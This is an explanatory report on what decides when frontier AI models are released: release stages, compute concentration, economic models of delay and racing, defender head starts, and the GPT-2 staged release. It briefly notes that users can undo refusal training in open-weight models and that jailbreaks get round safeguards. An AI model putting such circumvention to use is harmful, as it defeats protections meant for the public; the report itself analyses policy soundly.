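# Who decides when AI and other new technologies are released, and what limits that choice

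## What it means to control a release date

An AI model's release date is the first day that people outside the company that built it can use it. A few companies build frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and those companies largely decide when to release them, to whom and in what form. Rival companies, governments and the state of the technology can also change the date, and how much each matters varies by model.

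In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, chose to delay one public release, and a US government order then forced it to shut off a model it had already released. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, although its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026). The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, and within hours the company was shutting the new model off for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

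### The stages of a release

A model reaches the public in steps, and someone can stop it at most of these steps. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division makes it easier to see who can stop a release.

The first stage is training, in which the company adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process rewards successful attempts. Outsiders seldom know much about a model at this point, so in practice the company is usually the only party that can stop training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models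 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The next month, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. The owners of the chips could also stop training in theory. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

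Developers test snapshots of a model while they are still training it. Outside testers often take part. Government organisations were among those that examined Mythos Preview, but Anthropic used their evidence in its own risk assessment and kept control of the decision. OpenAI's rules also keep the decision inside the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

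Internal deployment is a company's use of its model in its own work. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before allowing widespread use by staff, the first time it had done so with any model. A company can also stop internal use after it has begun. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access.

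After that, the company can give outsiders access to the model. Trusted access means release only to vetted organisations or people, often for defensive or scientific work. The company chooses them and sets the terms. For example, the partners who received Mythos Preview could use it only for cybersecurity. General availability means release to any customer who signs up, with safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. The model still runs on computers that the company owns or rents, so the company can withdraw it, and a government can therefore order it to do so.

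A developer controls the release of an open-weight model only until it publishes the model's parameters. After that, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily undo any training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

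Models can skip stages. Mythos Preview itself never became generally available, and some Chinese developers routinely publish weights. "The release date" is therefore ambiguous, though it usually means the date of general availability. Disputes over whether a company held something back are often about which stage counts as release.

### How few firms work at the frontier

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (last updated in late November 2026), "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of computing power for five of them, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

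| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges are wide because the evidence is uncertain. The figure for Anthropic, for example, relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic's electrical capacity was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 gives a ratio nearer 42%. The order of the companies could therefore change, but the number of companies probably would not. All five are American. China's six leading AI firms matter too, mostly as publishers of open weights, but by Epoch AI's count they earn about a tenth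 of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Jack Corrigan's 2025 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, attributes the small number of AI developers to four chokepoints: computing, data, access to existing models, and distribution. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies also pay skilled staff to work on research that may fail, and a rich company can absorb more failures. Developers now train new models partly on text generated by other models, so a company with a strong model can produce more training data. Google and Meta can distribute a model to people who already use their products, while Anthropic sells part of its output through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

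Plenty of computing power lies outside these five frontier labs. Their estimated capacity adds up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by the end of 2025. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

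All of this shows that a few firms dominate, but concentration is only weak evidence of discretion, which is a firm's freedom to choose its release date without losing what it hoped to gain by choosing. AT&T could hold back the answering machine because it had a monopoly on American telephone service and no rival was about to sell one. Five companies in a close race may each have very little of that freedom. OpenAI acknowledged its dependence on rivals' decisions in its own policy in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a model that it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). A firm can also lose discretion to its suppliers. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from Google and SpaceX, which both compete with it.

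### Four limits and one test

Four things can set a release date. The firm may prefer a certain day, out of caution or for commercial reasons. Waiting may put the firm at a disadvantage to its rivals, which can lead to preemption, releasing a product early so that a rival does not release one first. A government may forbid a release or attach conditions to it. And the model may not be technically ready, because it or its safeguards do not yet work or because there are too few chips to serve it.

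These limits do not all push the same way, and a formula makes the difference plain. Let *R* be the date on which the model is ready, *G* the date from which governments permit release, *F* the date the firm would choose if it had no rivals, and *C* the date by which competition would force its hand. Then, as a simplification,

release date = max( *R*, *G*, min( *F*, *C* ) ).

Readiness and permission set the earliest possible day. Competition can only pull the firm's preferred day forward, and never past that floor.

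A limit on a release date is binding if changing that limit alone would have moved the date. Suppose a model is ready on 1 March and can legally be released from 1 April. Its maker would like to wait until September but releases it in June because it expects pressure from a rival. Finishing the model sooner or getting permission earlier would not have changed the date. Without the rival, the maker would have waited until September, and if it had been in a hurry, it would have released the model on 1 April. The rival therefore explains why the release came no later, and the maker's reluctance explains why it came no earlier. A claim about what "set" the date should specify which of the two it is explaining.

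Sometimes no single change would have moved the date. If a model becomes ready on the same day that it becomes legal to release, removing one obstacle would still leave the other, even though the two together caused the delay. The formula also covers only the first release, but a government can act afterwards, as the US government did in June.

The practical difficulties are worse than the logical ones because motives are mixed. A company that is short of chips loses little by holding back a model that is expensive to run, and it may also sincerely believe the model is dangerous. Nobody can check whether it would still have held the model back if it had had enough chips or had thought the model was safe.

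Most of the evidence about motives also comes from the companies, and some of it deserves more trust than the rest. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its formal safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, which rules out the convenient explanation that the rules left the company no choice. The government's motives for the June order are harder to determine. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But the first public account of the government's reasons came from Anthropic, which had a product to defend and was guessing from a letter that gave no specifics.

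Whether a model is "ready" depends partly on its physical state, since a half-trained model is not ready by anyone's standard, and partly on a threshold that somebody chose. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and left that risk to its terms of service and to monitoring. A model could then be ready sooner without being any better. A threshold can also require more work before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework and so needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round safeguards. If that is right, a company that insisted on full resistance could not yet release anything. The test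 should therefore consider who set the standard. A delay to meet a firm's own threshold is largely the firm's choice, and a delay to meet a regulator's threshold is the government's. Only the remaining delay should be attributed to the technology.

### Lead time

If the test shows that a company did choose its release date, how much the choice achieved depends on lead time, the time between one firm having a capability and others offering an equivalent one. A firm with a two-week lead that refuses to sell for a year keeps the capability from the public for two weeks, and after that delays only its own sales. Lead time therefore limits what one firm can accomplish by waiting. Rivals can extend that limit by holding back too, because the lead lasts until another firm offers the capability.

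The best measurements are of the gap between closed and open-weight models. In mid-2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found it level with the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described that gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

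Chinese models probably lag the US frontier by four to seven months, and it is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Estimates differ partly because of method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes that models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model and a US one seldom have the same score. One can compare the Chinese model with the frontier model scoring just above it or just below it, but one choice overstates the gap and the other understates it. The alternative is to fit smooth lines through both series and measure the distance between them.

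These figures measure the time between releases, which differs slightly from lead time because a firm has a capability before it releases it. For Mythos Preview, counting from the start of internal use adds six weeks. On the other hand, another closed developer may match the capability well before any open-weight model does, which would shorten the lead. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest recorded jumps in cyber capability in two closed models from different companies, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A closed rival ends the first firm's hold over customers, but its model still has safeguards and a company able to enforce them, which an equivalent open-weight model does not.

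A single number also hides differences in how fast people can find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these differences by defining *T<sub>i</sub>* as the time until group *i* can first use an adequate substitute for the withheld capability, whether through theft, a foreign release, resale through intermediaries, or independent development. If each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, the rates add up to *λ<sub>i</sub>*, the average wait is 1/*λ<sub>i</sub>* years, and the probability that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*λ<sub>i</sub>t*</sup>. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain shared software. At those rates, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without a substitute after a year of withholding.

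The rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. The structure still shows that holding a model back to slow attackers can slow defenders more, and that withholding works best against casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other route and whose rate is close to zero. Giving selected defenders the model first is meant to address the imbalance, and AISI treats the time before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for this purpose. In Commey's model, these defenders get a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If attackers need four months to find one, an organisation that takes six to install its repairs gets no head start.

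## What economic models predict about when firms release

Economists have described two opposing forces that affect whether a firm uses its lead time to wait. A firm without rivals may delay a product that would take sales from its existing products, while a firm in a close race may release earlier than it would like because a rival could release first.

### The replacement effect

Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year from an old product and could earn 15 from a new one that replaces it. The new product would add only 5 a year to the monopolist's earnings, while a newcomer with no existing product would gain the full 15. This is the replacement effect, which goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

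Arrow studied how much firms invest in inventions that cut production costs, but his reasoning extends easily to release dates. If a finished product would add little to a firm's profits, the firm loses little with each month of delay.

The effect depends on the monopolist not expecting a rival to release the new product first. If a newcomer could sell it, the monopolist would be choosing between 15 and whatever was left of its old sales, instead of between 15 and 10, and would lose most of its reason to wait.

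Even a secure monopolist can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later paper on the same question, models markets in which customers have different tastes and only the innovator sells the new product. If the new product is better than the old one, a monopolist that sells both gains more from innovating than a newcomer facing a rival. One reason is that the monopolist sets both prices, while the newcomer competes against the old product. So the replacement effect does not imply that dominant firms generally withhold better products. The effect is strongest when the new product brings in few new customers and little extra spending. An AI company whose subscribers pay the same monthly fee for a better model could be in that position.

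### Preemption

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models firms deciding when to adopt a technology that lowers their costs. Adopting first brings profits at the rival's expense, but waiting can make adoption cheaper. Each firm commits to a date at the outset, and the firms adopt at different times.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) instead models firms that react to each other. Suppose two firms would both do best by launching in December. If one expects the other to wait until then, it can launch in November and take most of the market. The other firm, anticipating this, can launch in October. The dates keep getting earlier until a launch would be so costly or poor that going first is no better than going second.

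Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, two rivals can both adopt late in equilibrium, meaning that neither would do better by changing its date alone. Their result that leader and follower end up equally well off holds for two firms but not for larger groups.

The size of the leader's head start also matters, but its effect depends on the technology. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that if firms that are behind cannot jump into the lead, even an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make them give up the patent race. The leader can then take its time like a monopolist. In AI, open-weight models match the frontier within months and closed rivals can do so sooner, so a small head start probably gives a company little of this security.

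### A worked example

The two forces fit into one small calculation. The numbers are purely illustrative.

A firm has a finished model. Each day of waiting costs it *r* in lost revenue and *p* in the risk that a rival overtakes it. Releasing the model immediately would cause expected harm of *h*. Safety work reduces that harm at a rate *k* per day, so after *t* days it is *h e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>. The firm bears only a share *a* of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Its total cost is

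(*r* + *p*)*t* + *a h e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>.

One more day of waiting costs *r* + *p* and saves the firm *a k h e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>. The saving shrinks every day, so the firm should release when the two are equal:

best wait = (1/*k*) ln( *a k h* / (*r* + *p*) ).

If *a k h* is smaller than *r* + *p*, the firm should release at once. The table uses *h* = 1,000 and *k* = 0.02, so harm falls by about 2% a day.

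| Who decides | Cost of a day's wait | Share of harm borne | Best wait | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with rivals (*r* = 2, *p* = 2) | 4 | half | 46 days | 400 |
| Firm without rivals (*r* = 2, *p* = 0) | 2 | half | 80 days | 200 |
| Firm without rivals whose new product mostly replaces its own sales (*r* = 0.5, *p* = 0) | 0.5 | half | 150 days | 50 |
| Society as a whole | 3 | all | 95 days | 150 |

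Society loses 3 for each day of delay because users, as well as the firm, miss out on the product's benefits. Compared with the best release date for society, the racing firm releases about seven weeks early, the ordinary monopolist about two weeks early, and the monopolist protecting its old product nearly eight weeks late. A long delay is therefore poor evidence of caution, since the firm that waits longest here cares no more about harm than the firm that waits least.

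Liability can correct some of this. The ordinary monopolist would choose society's date if it bore two thirds of the harm, because it also bears two thirds of the daily cost of waiting. The racing firm would have to bear four thirds of the harm, so making it pay for all the harm would not be enough and would move its release only from day 46 to day 80.

The calculation assumes that only the firm's own release causes harm, but a rival's release of an equally dangerous model would end much of the public benefit of waiting. It also assumes a constant risk *p* of being overtaken, though that risk would change from day to day.

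### Standards, taxes and waiting periods

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a fuller version of the race. Two firms develop AI models that improve over time, but at a slowing rate, and better models do less harm. The first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market, 70% in the main numerical case, even if the second firm's model is much better.

In Qi's model, which measures time in abstract units, the best release date for society is 2.64. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, but with a rival, both firms release at 0.38. Qi measures social welfare as benefits minus harms, with later ones counting for less. The monopolist's date scores 0.702 out of a best possible 0.705, while the race scores −0.587, so almost all the damage comes from the race.

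In this model, a tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78 and recovers 54% of the lost welfare, because each firm still wants to beat the other. Promises to wait can delay release to 2.40, but only if each firm can observe the other's conduct and expects to suffer for breaking its word. A minimum quality standard does best. Set at the right level, it stops any firm from releasing before 2.64, so neither gains by rushing. Qi also concludes that adding firms makes releases earlier, which would put competition policy at odds with safety.

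Compulsory waiting periods fare worst in Qi's paper. Qi concludes that if firms had to declare a model finished, freeze it, and then wait for a period *Δ* before release, they would declare it finished exactly *Δ* earlier. Their models would reach the public on the same day as before but less finished, so a rule meant to allow more time for safety would backfire.

The paper's own equations do not support this conclusion. Let *v*(*a*) be the value of a model frozen at time *a*, *s* the firm's market share and *ρ* the rate at which firms discount later profits. A firm that declares at *a* earns

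*e*<sup>−*ρ*(*a*+*Δ*)</sup> *v*(*a*) *s* = *e*<sup>−*ρΔ*</sup> × [ *e*<sup>−*ρa*</sup> *v*(*a*) *s* ].

The part in square brackets is what the firm would earn by releasing at *a* with no waiting period. The rule multiplies every possible payoff by the same number, so no firm has a reason to change its date. Firms would declare at 0.38, as before, and release at 0.38 + *Δ* with the same quality. In the main numerical case, this would be a slight improvement because the rule postpones a rushed release that does more harm than good.

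If firms could keep improving a model during the waiting period, they would declare early. When the wait is short, they could declare *Δ*, the length of the wait, sooner and release on the same date and at the same quality as they would have without it, so the waiting period would change nothing. Qi expects waiting periods to improve quality if firms can keep improving the model. The warning about waiting periods is therefore unproven, but the argument for standards does not depend on it.

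That argument requires a regulator who can measure quality, and Qi concedes that a vague standard may only delay release. The economic model also assumes that a better AI system is always a safer one. This assumption suits a chatbot that makes mistakes, but not a system like Mythos Preview, which is dangerous because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### When competition makes firms hurry, and when it makes them wait

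*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms that must discover whether their products are safe. Each can launch in the first of two periods or wait until the second. Launching reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits can run tests, but they might miss a fault. The two products may share faults because AI companies use similar methods. If only one firm launches early, it keeps more than half the market later.

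Suppose, for example, that each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, that a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm with the whole market, that an unsafe one costs 1 in liability, and that tests catch every fault. Launching immediately then loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55), and the two firms would do better jointly if they waited. But if both products turn out to be safe, an early launcher keeps, say, 80% of the market in the second period instead of 50%.

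If the products share all their faults, both are safe 45% of the time, so the early start is worth 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. That exceeds the loss of 0.10, so both firms rush. If their faults are unrelated, both products are safe only about 20% of the time, and the early start is worth about 0.06. Neither firm would then launch alone. But a firm that expects the other to launch will launch too, because splitting the market also splits the first-period loss, to 0.05 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms hurry because each expects the other to, although both would earn more if they waited.

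Firms can wait for each other instead of racing when tests are poor and their products are similar. Each firm can then learn from a rival's launch, at no cost, whether its own product is safe, so each prefers to go second and too few launch early. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the typical outcome shifts from a race to too few early launches, and then to none, because the danger is great enough to deter a firm even if it has no rival.

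Choi and colleagues propose setting liability first. For a monopolist, the right liability is the social harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. By the same reasoning, the monopolist in the worked example was liable for two thirds of the harm. Governments could then weaken the race by reducing the advantage of going first or by encouraging a wider range of technologies. Choi and colleagues favour direct regulation where fear of missing out is the cause of the race.

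One of its suggestions is public support for open-weight models, which make it easier for customers to switch. But Qi concludes that if a slower firm is about to give away an open-weight model, the leader has a reason to release sooner, while it can still charge a high price. Both effects are plausible, but neither paper measures them.

The Toulouse model has a more careful account of what firms know than Qi's, but its firms cannot choose how much to spend on safety, and both have the same abilities. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm completely, which would never be true of open weights and may not be true of a hosted AI model that has already helped someone steal data.

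### Giving defenders the model first

Both of those models treat release as a single event. A company can also give an AI model to trusted defenders before everyone else, and Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Oracle's Gambit* how long that head start should last. In their model, a laboratory chooses the length of the head start, and then a defender and an attacker race to deal with the same software flaws.

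Each round of the race lasts a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), or work backwards from the defender's patch. Each step has a certain chance of success each week, and a better AI model raises the chances for whoever has it.

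The estimated chances for Mythos Preview imply that a defender needs about ten weeks on average to find one flaw and ship a patch, while an attacker with the same model needs about seven weeks to find the flaw and write an exploit. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the overall level of capability. Attacks became more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34) when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but defenders' losses barely changed. The frequency fell to 0.26 when only the defender had Mythos Preview.

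For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of early access assuming two flaws, or 12 weeks assuming one. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades. Some period of early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade.

That range is less reliable than it sounds. The estimates came from five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different expert, such as a malware specialist or a compliance officer. The random draws reflect how much these five answers differed, so they would not show whether all five were wrong in the same direction. The researchers also chose the cost of delay, by looking for the range of costs in which a limited head start was optimal and picking a value inside it.

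The model of Landolt and colleagues assumes that the laboratory has no rivals and counts defenders' losses as its own, and both assumptions favour waiting longer to release. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the company sold a model of the same class to the public, though with safeguards that the economic model does not include. Open-weight models have recently taken about 24 weeks to catch up, so attackers might have had a substitute before a 24-week head start ended.

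Commey's model allows for that. If defenders deploy protection at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ* and early access lasts *τ* years, the chance that defenders finish in time is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*</sup>).

At Commey's illustrative rates (*μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95), 168 days gives defenders about a 58% chance, and nine weeks gives them about a third. No head start would raise the chance above 72%. If defenders are slow and attackers are quick (for example, *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4), even a full year gives defenders only an 11% chance.

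Commey also compares early access for defenders with three other policies: keeping the model under the company's control, publishing its weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost no safeguards. The comparison adds up benefits and harms for 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of combinations, early access in 31.3%, company control in 18.3%, and publishing weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Company control did best where many unskilled people would misuse the model and skilled attackers had few other ways to get a model.

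These percentages are shares of combinations within ranges that Commey chose, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on those ranges. Company control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The model is more useful as a list of what a company would need to know before claiming that a delay protects people, starting with how quickly defenders can put repairs in place.

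### Predictions that real cases can test

The clearest test of the replacement effect is how a firm responds when a rival appears. A firm that was holding back a new product to protect an old one should release the new one soon afterwards, with no new safety finding to explain the change. A firm that was waiting for chips or still finishing the engineering could not respond so quickly. The test cannot be applied if no rival appears, and a dominant firm can sometimes prevent one from appearing by buying a potential rival and ending its project.

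Lead time should also predict how long firms wait. Qi expects a firm with a large jump in capability to take longer over its release and a firm with a small improvement to hurry. If preemption matters, a company that says it is holding a model back for safety should find this easier when it is months ahead, and should become less cautious as others catch up. If companies with close rivals regularly hold models back for long periods, then firms lose less by coming second than the racing models assume.

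Qi further predicts that rivals will release at nearly the same time, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within about two weeks. This is weak evidence, because companies may release together after receiving similar chips at similar times, and when releases are frequent, some will coincide by chance. The prediction also does not follow cleanly from Qi's model. At the date when both firms are supposed to release, each would earn more by letting the other go first and waiting until time 2.40 to release a better product, which suggests one early release and one late one. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that releases can cluster in races with more than two firms, so a cluster is compatible with preemption but is not a sign of it.

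The order of events is better evidence of whether a firm is racing its rivals or learning from them. A racing firm tries to release first. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that is learning from others waits until a rival's product has been in use for a while, and holds back if that product goes wrong. This should be most common where products are similar and tests before launch reveal little. Choi and colleagues suggest that their model also applies to driverless cars.

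Promises to wait should break down when releasing first is very valuable. Qi sees confirmation of this in Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said afterward that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. The decision fits the prediction, but one company's decision cannot show how common the pattern is.

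Government rules offer a cleaner comparison. A quality standard should delay release until the model passes, and a fixed waiting period should delay it by the length of the period. If Qi's published result were right, models held back by a compulsory wait would also be measurably worse than similar models that were not. Under the corrected reasoning, they would be just as good and would only come out later.

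Finally, Commey points out that restricting access to a model protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold over users' data, whether or not it gives defenders useful time. A company that restricts a model for security reasons should widen access once the important repairs are in place, or once attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. If it doesn't, commercial motives or a shortage of chips become the more likely explanation.

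## Early AI cases that rivals ended: GPT-2, face search and Google's chatbots

Between 2011 and 2023, several companies built AI systems that they chose not to release, and in each case someone else then offered something similar. The systems were OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, face-search tools at Google and Facebook, and chatbots at Google and Anthropic. An equivalent of GPT-2 appeared after about six months, while Google's face search had no obvious rival for more than five years. Google opened its chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch. In 2023 it had still not released face search, although a start-up had begun using a similar tool six years earlier.

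### GPT-2's four releases

GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, which lets it write text. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, more coherently than earlier models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, withholding the parameters of the other three, the training data and the training code.

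OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

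In May OpenAI named its approach staged release, which means making a system available in steps, in this case in larger and larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Concern about misuse of the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
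| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.56 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between stages, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others might publish an equivalent, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already public. It also gave the larger versions to four outside research groups.

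Some of their findings were reasons to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described a Cornell University survey in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

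Other findings favoured release. People rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the half-sized version's 6.72, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this small difference as a reason for publishing. The company had also seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no examples of them doing it. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

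OpenAI never said in advance what result would stop the next release of GPT-2. In August it released a model twice as large as the last, and wrote in the same post that the Cornell and other results had made the company "generally more cautious". It said, however, that a partner's finding or malicious use of the August version could change its plans for the full model.

### Who copied GPT-2, and what it cost

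The first close copy of GPT-2 came in late May 2019, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their model, Grover, specialised in fake news, and people trusted its propaganda more than that written by humans. Like OpenAI, the team withheld the largest version from the public, but they published its training code and emailed the model to researchers who asked. The lead author told Toby Shevlane that he checked these requests mostly by searching for the person's name online. Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

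In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had almost no experience with the tools. OpenAI's head of policy spoke to him the next day and described how propagandists might use GPT-2, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers of more dangerous systems would one day need to be able to take their time without other people rushing ahead of them. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his model, which turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

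On 22 August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model that performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the half-sized version. *OpenGPT-2* puts the computing cost at about $50,000. The whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this was wasted and that a patient person could have trained the model for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

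All these teams trained their models on Google's computers, and Google gave the students their computing for free. Gokaslan's explanation was that each published copy advertised Google's own AI chips, which for a while were much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on than Nvidia's. OpenAI's plan therefore depended partly on Google, which had a commercial reason to help people undermine the plan. Google's staff did ask the Brown students to release their model quietly.

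Established companies mostly cooperated. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but withheld the parameters. An OpenAI employee attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity.

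Shevlane argues from this record that staged release depends on coordination, because a single defector is enough to end the delay. A company can order its researchers not to publish, and it employs lawyers and public relations staff who worry about the consequences. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing, and those researchers build careers on it. The field is also fragmented. In 2020, one leading conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Because AI research advances in small steps, most of the methods needed to copy a new model are already public.

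The cost of training a model determines how many people have to cooperate to hold it back. At $50,000, they included students with a sponsor, and they would now include almost anyone who can program. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model comparable to GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). Restraint by a few companies would have been useless at that price, so a developer that relies on coordination has to use the time before the price falls.

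### What set GPT-2's release date

The simplest measure of OpenAI's lead is the six months between its announcement and the Brown students' publication of their copy. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months. The lead was longer if measured from when OpenAI first had the capability. Staff were experimenting with early versions in 2018, and some urged the company not to release GPT-2 before the US elections that November.

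OpenAI could have published the full model in February but was reluctant to. Why it ended the delay when it did is less clear. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision. But OpenAI had announced in August, before the Brown students published, that it planned to release the full model in a few months, so the copies probably moved the date by weeks at most. From 22 August, anyone could download a near-equivalent, yet OpenAI withheld its own model for nearly eleven more weeks.

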